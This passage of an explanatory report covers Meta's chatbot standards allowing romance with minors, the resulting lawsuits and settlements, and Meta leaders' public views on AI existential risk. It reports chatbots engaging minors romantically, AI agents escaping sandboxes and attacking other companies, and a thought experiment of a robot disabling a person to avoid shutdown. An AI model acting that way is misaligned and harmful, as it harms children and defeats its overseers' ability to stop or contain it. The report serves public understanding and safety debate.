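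The claim about parental controls is the most damaging but among the least direct. In the March 2024 exchange, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". This is an unnamed employee's account of what product leaders said Zuckerberg had decided, and the leaders may have reported him accurately or used his name to end an argument. But the chatbots had no such controls for children when Common Sense Media tested them in August 2025, so somebody at Meta had either decided against adding the controls or failed to add them.

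Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. Stone relied on the first point, saying that even the documents the state selected "clearly show" Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create underage ones for romance.

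Stone described the February 2024 message fairly, but it helps Meta less than he implied. The message concerned explicit conversations and contained no objection to romantic ones. Its phrase "at least younger teens" also leaves open what older teenagers could do. The chatbot standards drew a very similar line, allowing romance with a child but forbidding descriptions of sexual acts. Together with the messages about romance chatbots for under-18s, this similarity suggests that the rule followed the company's thinking in 2024, though it does not prove that the rule came from Zuckerberg. Stone's word "erroneous" implies that the rule contradicted that thinking.

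The second instruction was clearer, since Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with Sinha and Davis that adults should not have romances with childlike characters. If Zuckerberg gave that instruction, Meta did not carry it out. More than a year later, the Journal's testers could still have such romances. The newspaper sent Meta transcripts of conversations with a sexualised schoolgirl character in February 2025, and the character was still available in April.

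## What did courts, regulators and Meta do after the rules became public?

Meta deleted the passages on romance with children when Reuters asked about them, but it did not explain how they had got into the chatbot standards. On 15 August 2025, the day after the Reuters report, Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into whether Meta's AI products enabled the exploitation of children and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. Hawley, who had co-signed the 2023 letter about the LLaMA leak, chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. He asked Zuckerberg to provide every draft of the standards and records of who had made the decisions by 19 September. Neither Hawley nor Meta appears to have published those records.

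### Letters and orders in 2025

On 25 August, 44 state attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in their states, signed a joint letter warning 13 technology companies that they would hold them responsible for products that harmed children, according to Particle News' *44 Attorneys General Warn AI Companies Over Child Safety Failures*. The attorneys general singled out Meta because of reports by Reuters and The Wall Street Journal. The letter had no legal force, but many of the signers were already suing Meta over Facebook and Instagram.

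In September Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Zuckerberg to bar minors from Meta's chatbots. Two years earlier, Markey had urged the company not to release them to young users until it understood the effects, but Meta did so anyway.

On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children, how they made money from users' engagement, and what they told parents. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which lets it compel answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study usually ends in a public report and imposes no penalty by itself.

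### What Meta changed by its own decision

Meta made interim changes at the end of August 2025. It said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or potentially inappropriate romance with teenagers, and to point them to expert help instead. It also limited teenagers to AI characters meant for education and creativity. Common Sense Media's retest two weeks later showed that the training had not fully worked.

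On 17 October Meta announced parental controls for children's conversations with chatbots, planned for early 2026 (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*). Parents would be able to turn off one-to-one chats with AI characters, but not the general assistant, Meta AI. Staff had asked for such a switch by March 2024, but Meta promised it only after a public scandal, more than a year and a half later.

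Meta went further on 23 January 2026, saying it would close AI characters to teenagers worldwide within weeks, until it had finished a new version with parental controls. The closure covered accounts registered with a teenager's birth date and people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers. Including the second group partly addressed the problem with false birth dates that the Journal had found. Teenagers could still use Meta AI.

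Meta presented this as a pause for product work. It came ten days before New Mexico's case went to trial and in the same month the state's filing about chatbots became public. The timing suggests the lawsuit influenced the decision, though Meta had other reasons to act by then, including the FTC's questions.

### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram in December 2023, before anyone at the company wrote the messages about chatbots that his office later quoted. The state's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes how the case then proceeded in two phases.

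In the first phase, from 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury decided whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would not have used it if they had known. The jury counted 75,000 violations and chose the highest penalty the law allows for each:

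75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

For comparison, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024. The jurors had heard McCoy's evidence about the chatbot that Meta tested and never released, but their count does not separate chatbots from anything else. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict and would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

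### What the judge found about chatbots

Biedscheid heard the second phase in May without a jury. The state argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. Courts usually apply the idea to things like polluted water. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a factory and argued that a court may order a factory to stop polluting but may not close it or redesign what it makes. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it to rule against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory and the psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as the pollution.

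Most of the judge's findings on 6 August concern features of social media. He cited a 2019 document in which Meta's staff reported that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In a 2020 internal chat, an employee blamed the "People You May Know" feature for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. The judge also accepted an expert's estimate that 21% of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such concerns, but the judge found their approach too narrow.

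Four of the judgment's 201 paragraphs concern chatbots. One records testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions, and about the dangers to users under 18. The other three contain the chatbot order and the reasons for it. Biedscheid did not cite the chatbot standards, the staff messages or Zuckerberg's reported instructions. He made no finding that a chatbot had harmed a particular child, and he did not rule on who at Meta was responsible for the rules.

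The judge did reject one of Meta's defences. The company had spent much of both trials explaining how teenagers get around its age checks, yet, he wrote, it "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using the chatbots as instructed. He found it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that adolescents and others would use them mischievously or maliciously. A year earlier, Meta had dismissed the Journal's tests as hypothetical. The judge's finding means Meta should have planned for such conversations, though it doesn't establish how often they happen.

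### The order on romantic and sexualised chats

Biedscheid ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must also prohibit and prevent adults there from using its chatbots to simulate or discuss a romantic or sexualised interaction with someone under 18.

The ban for minors is stricter than Meta's old standards, because it covers romance as well as sex. It applies up to the age of 18, so it also covers the teenagers whom campaigners thought the standards had left exposed. The ban for adults deals with the childlike characters that Sinha and Davis had wanted to block in 2024. Its wording is broad enough to also cover an adult telling a chatbot about abuse they suffered as a child. Biedscheid probably did not mean to forbid that, but he made no exception for it.

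Test results from Meta's unreleased chatbot suggest that the company may find it hard to comply literally with the chatbot order. The judge did not say how to test the chatbots or what failure rate, if any, he would tolerate. He said elsewhere that he had tried to set "objective, identifiable requirements", but his limits on notifications and time fit that description much better than the chatbot order does.

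Biedscheid's orders also appear not to cover Meta AI in WhatsApp. He excluded the app because it does not recommend strangers or harmful content to adolescents. That reasoning applies to predators, but it does not address the chatbot, which Common Sense Media had tested there. The state could argue that the chatbot paragraph covers WhatsApp because it refers to Meta's chatbots in general, but the orders explicitly exclude WhatsApp.

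Meta must meet its obligations for five years from 6 August 2026 and report on its progress to the court and the state every six months. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses while it appeals. Courts normally don't enforce a judgment during an appeal if the losing side posts such a bond, so the chatbot order may have no practical effect until the appeal ends.

The day after the ruling, Meta said it disagreed and would appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). By mid-September the two sides were arguing about trial costs. New Mexico wanted Meta to pay $5.45 million, including more than $2 million for expert witnesses, KUNM's *FRI* (2026) reported. An appeals court could still overturn the chatbot order, the payments or the nuisance finding.

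### What the judge refused to order

Biedscheid gave the state much less than it wanted. The $567 million goes into a fund, with $420 million for treating young people and the rest mainly for screening and prevention. He allowed five years of spending instead of the 15 the state had proposed. He also reduced the amount because other social media companies share responsibility for the harm, and he would not make Meta pay for new hospitals or clinics.

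He declined to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or the algorithms that choose what people see, for two main reasons. These features determine how other people's posts reach users, so restricting them could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech or Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Rivals use the same features, and he had power only over Meta. He also refused to end encryption on Facebook and turned down the state's request for a child safety monitor, whose task he thought too vague.

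The judge did not raise the First Amendment or Section 230 when discussing chatbots. This is consistent with Douek's distinction between hosting a user's words and producing one's own. Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, but Meta's software writes the chatbots' replies. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects those replies, so Meta may raise the question on appeal.

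Mike Masnick criticized the ruling on Techdirt, objecting to a judge deciding how internet products should work. He called Meta a terrible company that puts profit before safety, but thought judges lack the expertise for such decisions. He acknowledged that Meta itself had suggested many of the changes. His objection is stronger against the time limits than against the chatbot order, because Meta had already said its chatbots should never have had romantic conversations with children.

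### The settlement with nearly all the states

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. In their main case, from 2023, they accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding the risks. The settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Reports of $18 billion include a separate settlement with Texas for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

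Meta will probably pay less than the maximum. *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hunton, puts the expected total at about $12.2 billion over ten years. Meta would pay the maximum only if certain conditions were met, including that other social media companies accept similar duties. The expected payments average about $1.2 billion a year, less than three days of Meta's advertising revenue.

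Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was hearing the case of 29 of the states in a federal court in California, approved the settlement the same day, ending the trial before its fifth day. She first pressed the lawyers on the details, according to *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* (Atkins, 2026). Because Meta agreed to a court judgment, the states can ask the court to enforce Meta's promises. An independent auditor, chosen by Meta and a committee of states, will check whether the company keeps them. New Mexico's judge had refused to appoint such a monitor.

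The published summaries of the settlement list no rules for AI chatbots. Hunton describes limits on time, notifications and the display of likes, as well as new tools for parents and a feed that does not rely on recommendations. Meta must tell parents if a teenager repeatedly searches for terms about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but Hunton mentions no alert for teenagers who raise these subjects with a chatbot. The daily time limit may restrict chatbots indirectly, since teenagers reach many of them through Instagram.

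Torrez kept New Mexico out of the deal. He complained that it left out protections his state had already won at trial, according to the headline of Gioino (2026), *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. New Mexico has an order against chatbot romance with minors, and the other states do not appear to have one. Florida also stayed out and planned to go to trial.

Some attorneys general expect to turn to AI next. On the day of the settlement, Phil Weiser of Colorado said that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

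### The rules for teenagers

An American teenager's use of Meta's products now depends partly on Meta's choices and partly on where the teenager lives. New Mexico's terms could still change on appeal. In the other states, Meta has six months from the settlement to make most of the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so some may not arrive until late February 2027.

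| Subject | New Mexico judgment | Settlement with 47 states |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | At most 90 hours a month for under-18s | Two hours a day by default, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m.; a parent can lift both limits |
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, with exceptions for friends' messages and urgent alerts | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and, by default, during school hours |
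| Likes | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden unless a parent agrees |
| Finding children under 13 | Meta must try to build a prediction model within two years | Meta must set up a system for assessing age within one year |
| Romantic chats with AI | Banned for under-18s | No rule in the published summaries |
| Outside checks | Reports to the court twice a year | Independent auditor |

Texas agreed to similar terms, including a two-hour daily limit that a parent can lift, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture*.

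New Mexico's monthly limit is equivalent to about three hours a day and gives parents no choice. The other states set a lower limit of two hours that parents can remove, so it will mainly protect children whose parents leave it in place. NPR reported that this limit will fall to one hour if TikTok, YouTube and Snap agree to similar steps. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta called on TikTok and YouTube to join.

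Meta says it keeps teenagers in "Teen Accounts", which have stricter default settings. Biedscheid ordered the company to maintain these accounts in New Mexico and to require a parent's consent to change the defaults. He also ordered Meta to prevent adults from messaging minors they aren't connected to, and not to recommend minors' accounts to those adults. He noted that the company had made significant improvements for adolescents during the lawsuit, and therefore barred it from weakening the minimum protections without the state's or the court's agreement.

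Meta's January decision is still the broadest AI protection, because it closes the characters to teenagers worldwide. But the decision was voluntary, and Meta described it as temporary. In New Mexico, the company could reopen the characters only if they avoided romance with minors. Elsewhere it has promised parental controls, and no court has told it what the characters may say.

All of these rules depend on knowing a user's age, and Biedscheid called age verification "the key" to making the platforms safe. People of about 18 usually have a driving licence or an online history that reveals their age, but 13-year-olds often have neither. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 also restricts the collection of data from children under 13, including data that Meta could use to train software to recognise them. Biedscheid concluded that he could not order Meta to gather such data.

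He therefore adopted Meta's proposal, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must look for signs that users have lied about their age, ask suspected under-13s for proof, and mark their accounts for deletion if they don't provide it within 30 days. If Meta believes someone is under 18 but can't estimate a precise age, it must treat them as under 18 until they prove otherwise.

### How much of this liability concerns AI?

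Very little of the money relates to chatbots. The jury's $375 million was for misleading young people about Facebook and Instagram, and Biedscheid's $567 million pays for services to treat and prevent harm from social media. Mint's *Trouble mounts for Meta* gives the total as $942 million. Neither sum includes anything specifically for chatbots. The billions that Meta will pay the other states to settle are for claims about the design of its platforms and about children's data, plus about $459 million for old privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained Facebook users' data. The Los Angeles jury that found Meta negligent in March was also judging the design of Instagram.

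In October 2026 Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about their privacy, according to International Business Times Australia's *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty*. This lawsuit, filed in 2021, arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal and is separate from the state's child-safety case. It did not involve chatbots. Meta said it would appeal, and the award is on hold in the meantime.

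These sums relate almost entirely to matters other than AI, so they are a poor measure of how badly Meta has handled it. They are better evidence of how the company treated known risks to children on its older products, which its staff had documented for years. The only legal result on AI so far is one order in one state. The 2025 inquiries by lawmakers and regulators have not yet led to a penalty against Meta over its chatbots.

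## What have Meta's leaders said about existential risk, and on what grounds?

None of these court cases concerned human extinction, but Meta's leaders have discussed it publicly, and critics interpret the company's record in light of their statements. LeCun spoke about it most, at Meta and after he left. Zuckerberg has said less, and has usually discussed who should control AI rather than whether anyone can control it. Clegg, the former head of global policy, mostly argued that the danger was remote.

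### What LeCun called preposterous

LeCun made his best-known remarks on 13 June 2023, when Meta showed its latest research to journalists in Paris. He disagreed with recent warnings about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, had recently left Google and begun warning about AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a statement that AI could cause extinction.

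Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, reported that LeCun applied the word to the idea that people might accidentally build a superintelligent system that escapes their control before they notice. He told the BBC that fears of a threat to humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", according to the article's text as republished by 21st Century Chronicle. In the same article he said that computers would become more intelligent than humans, though not for many years, and that "if you realise it’s not safe you just don’t build it".

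LeCun's confidence therefore depended on how people would behave as well as machines. He told the journalists in Paris that humans "are not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in isolation, a claim that the inadequacy argument contradicts.

On 22 June LeCun argued at the Munk Debate in Toronto against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute on his side, and Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on the other. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The four speakers gave interviews beforehand to The Hub, a Canadian publication, in which LeCun explained his reasons at length.

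### Would an intelligent machine seek power?

LeCun answered fears of an AI takeover by arguing that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He said humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, like baboons and chimpanzees, while orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary, lack it. He added that the smartest people usually aren't the ones who want to lead. In his view, engineers would build machines "to be subservient to us", so the drive would never arise.

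Bengio's answer does not require any such drive. He told The Hub that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, because a system that is switched off cannot finish its task. Controlling its surroundings is useful too, and that could include pleasing or deceiving people. Philosophers call these instrumental goals because they serve some other goal.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had put the same point to LeCun in October 2019, in an argument on Facebook that Bengio also joined. He described a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. Suppose the reward is 1, and a person will switch the robot off on the way with probability *q*. Suppose also that the robot can disable that person first, at no cost. Its expected rewards are

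leave the person alone: 1 − q
disable the person: 1

A machine that maximises its expected reward will disable the person however small *q* is, without any instinct for survival or power.

LeCun replied that a robot's reason for staying on ends when the coffee arrives, and that only a very foolish designer would leave out a safeguard. In the example, a safeguard could be a penalty *h* for disabling someone, which changes the second reward to 1 − h. The robot then leaves the person alone whenever *h* is greater than *q*.

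Penalising harmful actions works for any harm the designer has thought of. The robot might still lock the door, or mislead the person about where it was going, if nobody had penalised those actions. So the disagreement is about whether designers can anticipate the harmful shortcuts open to a system more capable than they are. LeCun's remarks about baboons and orangutans are a good answer to films about resentful robots, but they do not address this question, because Russell and Bengio were making a claim about planning.

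### Objectives within guardrails

LeCun's larger answer was a different kind of machine. In a position paper of 2022, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a system with a model of the world, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a separate part that scores those results. The system searches for the actions with the best score. In later talks he divided the scores between the task and a set of guardrails. In simplified form, the system chooses its actions to minimise

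G(final state) + R(state 1) + R(state 2) + … + R(final state)

G measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal, and R adds a penalty for each predicted state that breaks a limit, such as one in which a person is harmed.

LeCun's design has an advantage over language models because its limits would apply to every plan before the machine acted, and engineers could read and change them. A language model's refusals are spread through its weights, and clever prompts can get round them. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a 2025 talk in which LeCun called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design", not by fine-tuning.

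Bengio objected that people find it very hard to state what they want. What designers write down will differ from what they intend, and a capable system can amplify the difference. In the formula, the system searches for plans with a low total cost. These include harmless plans and plans whose harm R does not capture. The more plans the system can consider, the more likely it is to find one of these harmful plans. A wrong prediction by the world model would have a similar effect, because the guardrails score predicted states, not real ones.

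LeCun has compared writing guardrails to making laws, which people have done for thousands of years to govern each other and companies. Legislators, like the people who write guardrails, don't foresee every abuse, and they amend laws afterwards. But the police and courts that enforce laws are about as capable as the people they restrain, and amending a law afterwards helps only if the first offence was survivable.

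He acknowledged to The Hub that his idea was untested, calling it "a potential solution, which we haven’t built. So we don’t know if it works." A few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I’m not worried," which does not follow from having an untested one.

Meta released an early component, I-JEPA, that June. During training, engineers hide large blocks of an image, and the program learns to predict an abstract description of what is missing instead of every missing pixel. Kahn reported that it was smaller and cheaper to run than many rivals and beat many earlier methods, though not the best, on vision tests. I-JEPA could help a machine predict its surroundings, but it had no goals or guardrails, so it could not show whether the safety part of the plan works.

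### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun did not think that the systems everyone was worrying about in 2023 would lead to human-level intelligence. He had a mathematical reason, which he showed on slides that year. If each token that a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course for good, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

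If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and that chance falls towards zero as answers grow longer. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Developers have since trained models to check and revise their work, so an answer can still be right after a wrong step.

His wider objection was that language models cannot reason or plan, and learn about the world only through text. He predicted to The Hub that they would disappear within five years, replaced by something "more controllable, more steerable". He held to this view as the technology improved:

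- In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI becoming clever enough to threaten humanity was "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported.
- In May 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that scaling up language models was "just not going to" produce human-level AI.
- In January 2026, after leaving Meta, he warned in The New York Times that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to NYU (2026).
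- On 16 September 2026 he told students at Sciences Po in Paris that language models were very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026)).

Yann LeCun's 2023 forecast that companies would drop language models within five years runs until June 2028. With less than two years left, the strongest systems were still built on language models, and some could plan tasks, which he had said in 2023 they could not do. Such systems may still stop short of human-level intelligence, but his forecast looks poor.

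LeCun called current language models "intrinsically unsafe" and said that if scaling them up did lead to human-level intelligence, as some people believe, the resulting systems would be intrinsically unsafe too. Kahn quotes him as saying of people who worry about language models, "They say it's not safe. They are right." He was relaxed because he expected a different technology to replace these models.

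Meta kept scaling up language models, and in 2025 Zuckerberg said superintelligence was coming into sight. People who quote LeCun to show that Meta sees no danger usually leave this out. If Zuckerberg is right, LeCun's argument gives no reassurance about the systems Meta is building. The Wall Street Journal's profile of LeCun, *He's Been Right About AI for 40 Years* (2025), reported that Meta had increasingly sidelined him as its approach moved away from his.

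### The comparison with aircraft

LeCun said that asking in 2023 how to make superintelligent AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered then, because no turbojet had been built, yet careful engineering later made it possible to cross an ocean in a jet "in complete safety". He suggested that Hinton and Bengio were showing a failure of imagination.

The comparison supports part of his case. People often cannot say how they will solve a problem before they have the technology, and that doesn't prove there is no solution. But engineers made jets safe partly by investigating crashes, each of which killed some people and left others to build better aircraft. Pessimists doubt that anyone would be left to learn from a superintelligent system's first serious failure. Aviation also became safe under strict government rules. Tegmark drew the same lesson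 from medicine, where companies must persuade a regulator that a drug is safe before they sell it. He said that governments imposed this requirement after companies had promised to regulate themselves and then killed many people with dangerous products.

LeCun answered that no such failure would happen. He said developers would begin with systems considerably less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (an isolated environment on a computer), and make them more capable step by step. If they could not make a system safe, they would stop. He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people seriously considered in the 1950s and abandoned as too dangerous. He also said that nobody has an incentive to build dangerous machines, because people won't want them, and that it would not happen "just because we are careless".

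The example of nuclear cars suits LeCun's argument, but governments did build nuclear weapons, despite the danger, because they feared that their enemies would. Whether AI is more like the cars or the weapons depends on how strongly companies and countries compete for it, and LeCun did not discuss competition between developers in the interview. He also did not address a limit of the gradual approach, that a system can behave well in every test and still behave differently when it has more power or can tell that nobody is testing it.

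### LeCun after Meta

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test and attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about this and similar incidents. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the incidents and was not worried "at all" about extinction, so the headline slightly misplaces the first phrase.

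LeCun blamed poor design and called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do", but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack another company, so he presumably meant they were pursuing their assigned task by an unexpected route. That fits his view that machines have no will of their own. It also fits Russell's example of the coffee robot, which harms someone while doing what its designers asked.

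LeCun's explanation does more to weaken his other assumption, made in 2023, that developers would keep untested systems in sandboxes. In 2026 he said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Pessimists would agree, and would add that a preventable failure is no comfort if the people responsible do not prevent it. LeCun can reply that better engineers would build better sandboxes. That is probably true, but it is a weaker claim than that nobody would be stupid enough to build a bad one.

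Since leaving Meta, he has also put more emphasis on the harm the warnings do. In May 2026 he said that some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded" and described effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has focused heavily on AI risk, as "super toxic". The distress he describes may be real, and Forlini notes that some employees of AI companies have sought counselling, but this is not evidence that the warnings are wrong.

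LeCun has worried about regulation throughout. In 2023 he opposed proposals to make developers obtain a licence before training very large models. OpenAI and Microsoft supported the proposals, and he said the companies behind them wanted to hold back open models and small competitors. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that three years later he told Forlini he feared extinction less than regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape the rules to protect themselves. He has commercial interests in this debate, since Meta stood to lose from licensing in 2023 and his new company, AMI Labs, is developing the alternative to language models that he recommends.

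### Zuckerberg, from 2017 to 2025

Zuckerberg's first widely reported remark on existential risk from AI came in July 2017. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, had just told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation. When asked about such views during a live video, Zuckerberg said he was optimistic, did not understand people who "drum up" doomsday scenarios, and found them "pretty irresponsible". He pointed to the lives that AI could save by diagnosing disease and preventing car crashes. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

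Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk gave much of an argument. Zuckerberg was weighing the benefits of near-term AI against a danger Musk expected from much more advanced systems, so both could have been right.

By 2024 Zuckerberg was more specific. In April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether Meta would keep releasing its models. He replied that nothing Meta or others were working on for the next year was close to posing an existential risk. He added that Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed in kind and the company thought releasing it would be irresponsible. His answer was limited to models then in development and allowed for withholding later ones, whereas he had earlier called the whole subject irresponsible.

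In his July 2024 essay on open models, Mark Zuckerberg distinguished intentional harm, where people use AI to do harm, from unintentional harm, where a system causes harm that nobody wanted. He put most of the catastrophic "science fiction" scenarios in the second group, including a model that copies itself or pursues a goal at humanity's expense, and argued that open models would be safer in this respect because more people could examine them. Outsiders do find flaws this way, but researchers cannot yet reliably determine a model's aims from its weights, and if they discovered a dangerous aim after release, Meta could not recall the files.

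Mark Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence" in July 2025, hours before Meta reported its earnings, as The Verge's Field noted. Meta wanted to put superintelligence in everyone's hands so that they could "direct it toward what they value", according to Madhyamam's *Mark Zuckerberg outlines vision for AI ‘personal superintelligence’*. Zuckerberg contrasted this with using AI to automate all valuable work. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its systems improve themselves slowly, and acknowledged new safety concerns without saying what they were. He did not name extinction as a danger. The risk he described at most length was that AI would replace people instead of helping them.

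### Power, control and the call for a slowdown

Zuckerberg gave his fullest account in August 2026, in *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta), an essay he published with Muse Glimmer. He again argued that safety depends on a balance of power, and he objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an "extreme concentration of power" can make it safe. Griffin and Wagner (2026) read this objection as a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*. The essay came out days after one of Meta's own models hacked another company, according to the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

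The technology newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg was redefining AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the older question is whether people can control the systems at all. Zuckerberg argues that people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other". LeCun made a similar argument in 2023, saying that bad actors would have powerful AI, but that good people were more numerous and better funded and would have more powerful AI.

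A balance of power is a sensible protection against a dictator or a monopoly, but only if each system does what its owner wants. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, giving one to every person multiplies the danger. Keeping such systems in one company would not solve that problem, since the company could lose control just as easily, but fewer systems would be easier to watch.

The disagreement became practical in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slower pace of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk supported him. Zuckerberg replied on 15 September, in a post on X, that each laboratory has both a duty and good reason to go only as fast as safe training allows. He gave several reasons, which ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) and Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate,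 rejects industry slowdown calls*, reported:

- Companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.
- Users will not want agents that ignore their instructions, so trustworthy models will win customers.
- Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same.
- Laboratories can devote most of their computing power to serving users instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said that Meta had committed to this.

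He also backed independent evaluators, one of Amodei's proposals, and wanted more of them. So he rejected a shared agreement to slow down, but he did not dismiss safety work or deny that a laboratory might need to slow down.

The delay of Muse is Zuckerberg's best evidence, because Meta lost time while its competitors moved ahead. It shows that a company can slow down alone for a few months. Amodei's proposal addresses a harder case, in which safety might require a much longer delay and a cautious company would fall behind permanently. Zuckerberg's post does not address that case.

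Liability also works less well as the possible harm grows. A company cannot pay more than it is worth. If it would cause harm of value *H* with probability *p*, and its total worth is *W*, the payment it should expect to make is at most

p × min(H, W)

The harm from a defective product (*H*) is usually much smaller than the company's worth (*W*), so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company good reason to take care. If a catastrophe causes damage many times greater than *W*, the company still can't lose more than *W*, and after an extinction there would be no one to sue. The incentive Zuckerberg relied on is therefore weakest for the danger that prompted Amodei's proposal.

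Customers also give companies only a partial incentive to make AI safe. They will avoid an agent that fails to do what they asked, but they can't detect one that behaves well now but would behave badly with more power. At about the same time, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that safety was an engineering matter and that the market would hold companies to account. Zuckerberg agreed, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

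A month later Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, called Zuckerberg an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. She argued that a coordinated slowdown cannot work if one leading company refuses to join. Whatever Zuckerberg's reasons, if Meta's models are among the best, the other companies have to choose between slowing down and keeping up with Meta. Forlini also doubted that a coordinated slowdown had ever been realistic, and Meta's refusal is probably not the only obstacle.

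### Clegg's case that the danger was remote

Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, defended Meta's models on BBC radio in July 2023, the day after the company released Llama 2. He said that warnings of existential risk concerned systems that did not yet exist and that could think for themselves and reproduce. He said the models Meta was giving away fell far short of that and were in many ways "quite stupid". At the British government's AI safety summit that November, he warned against letting distant dangers crowd out nearer ones, such as AI's effect on the following year's elections.

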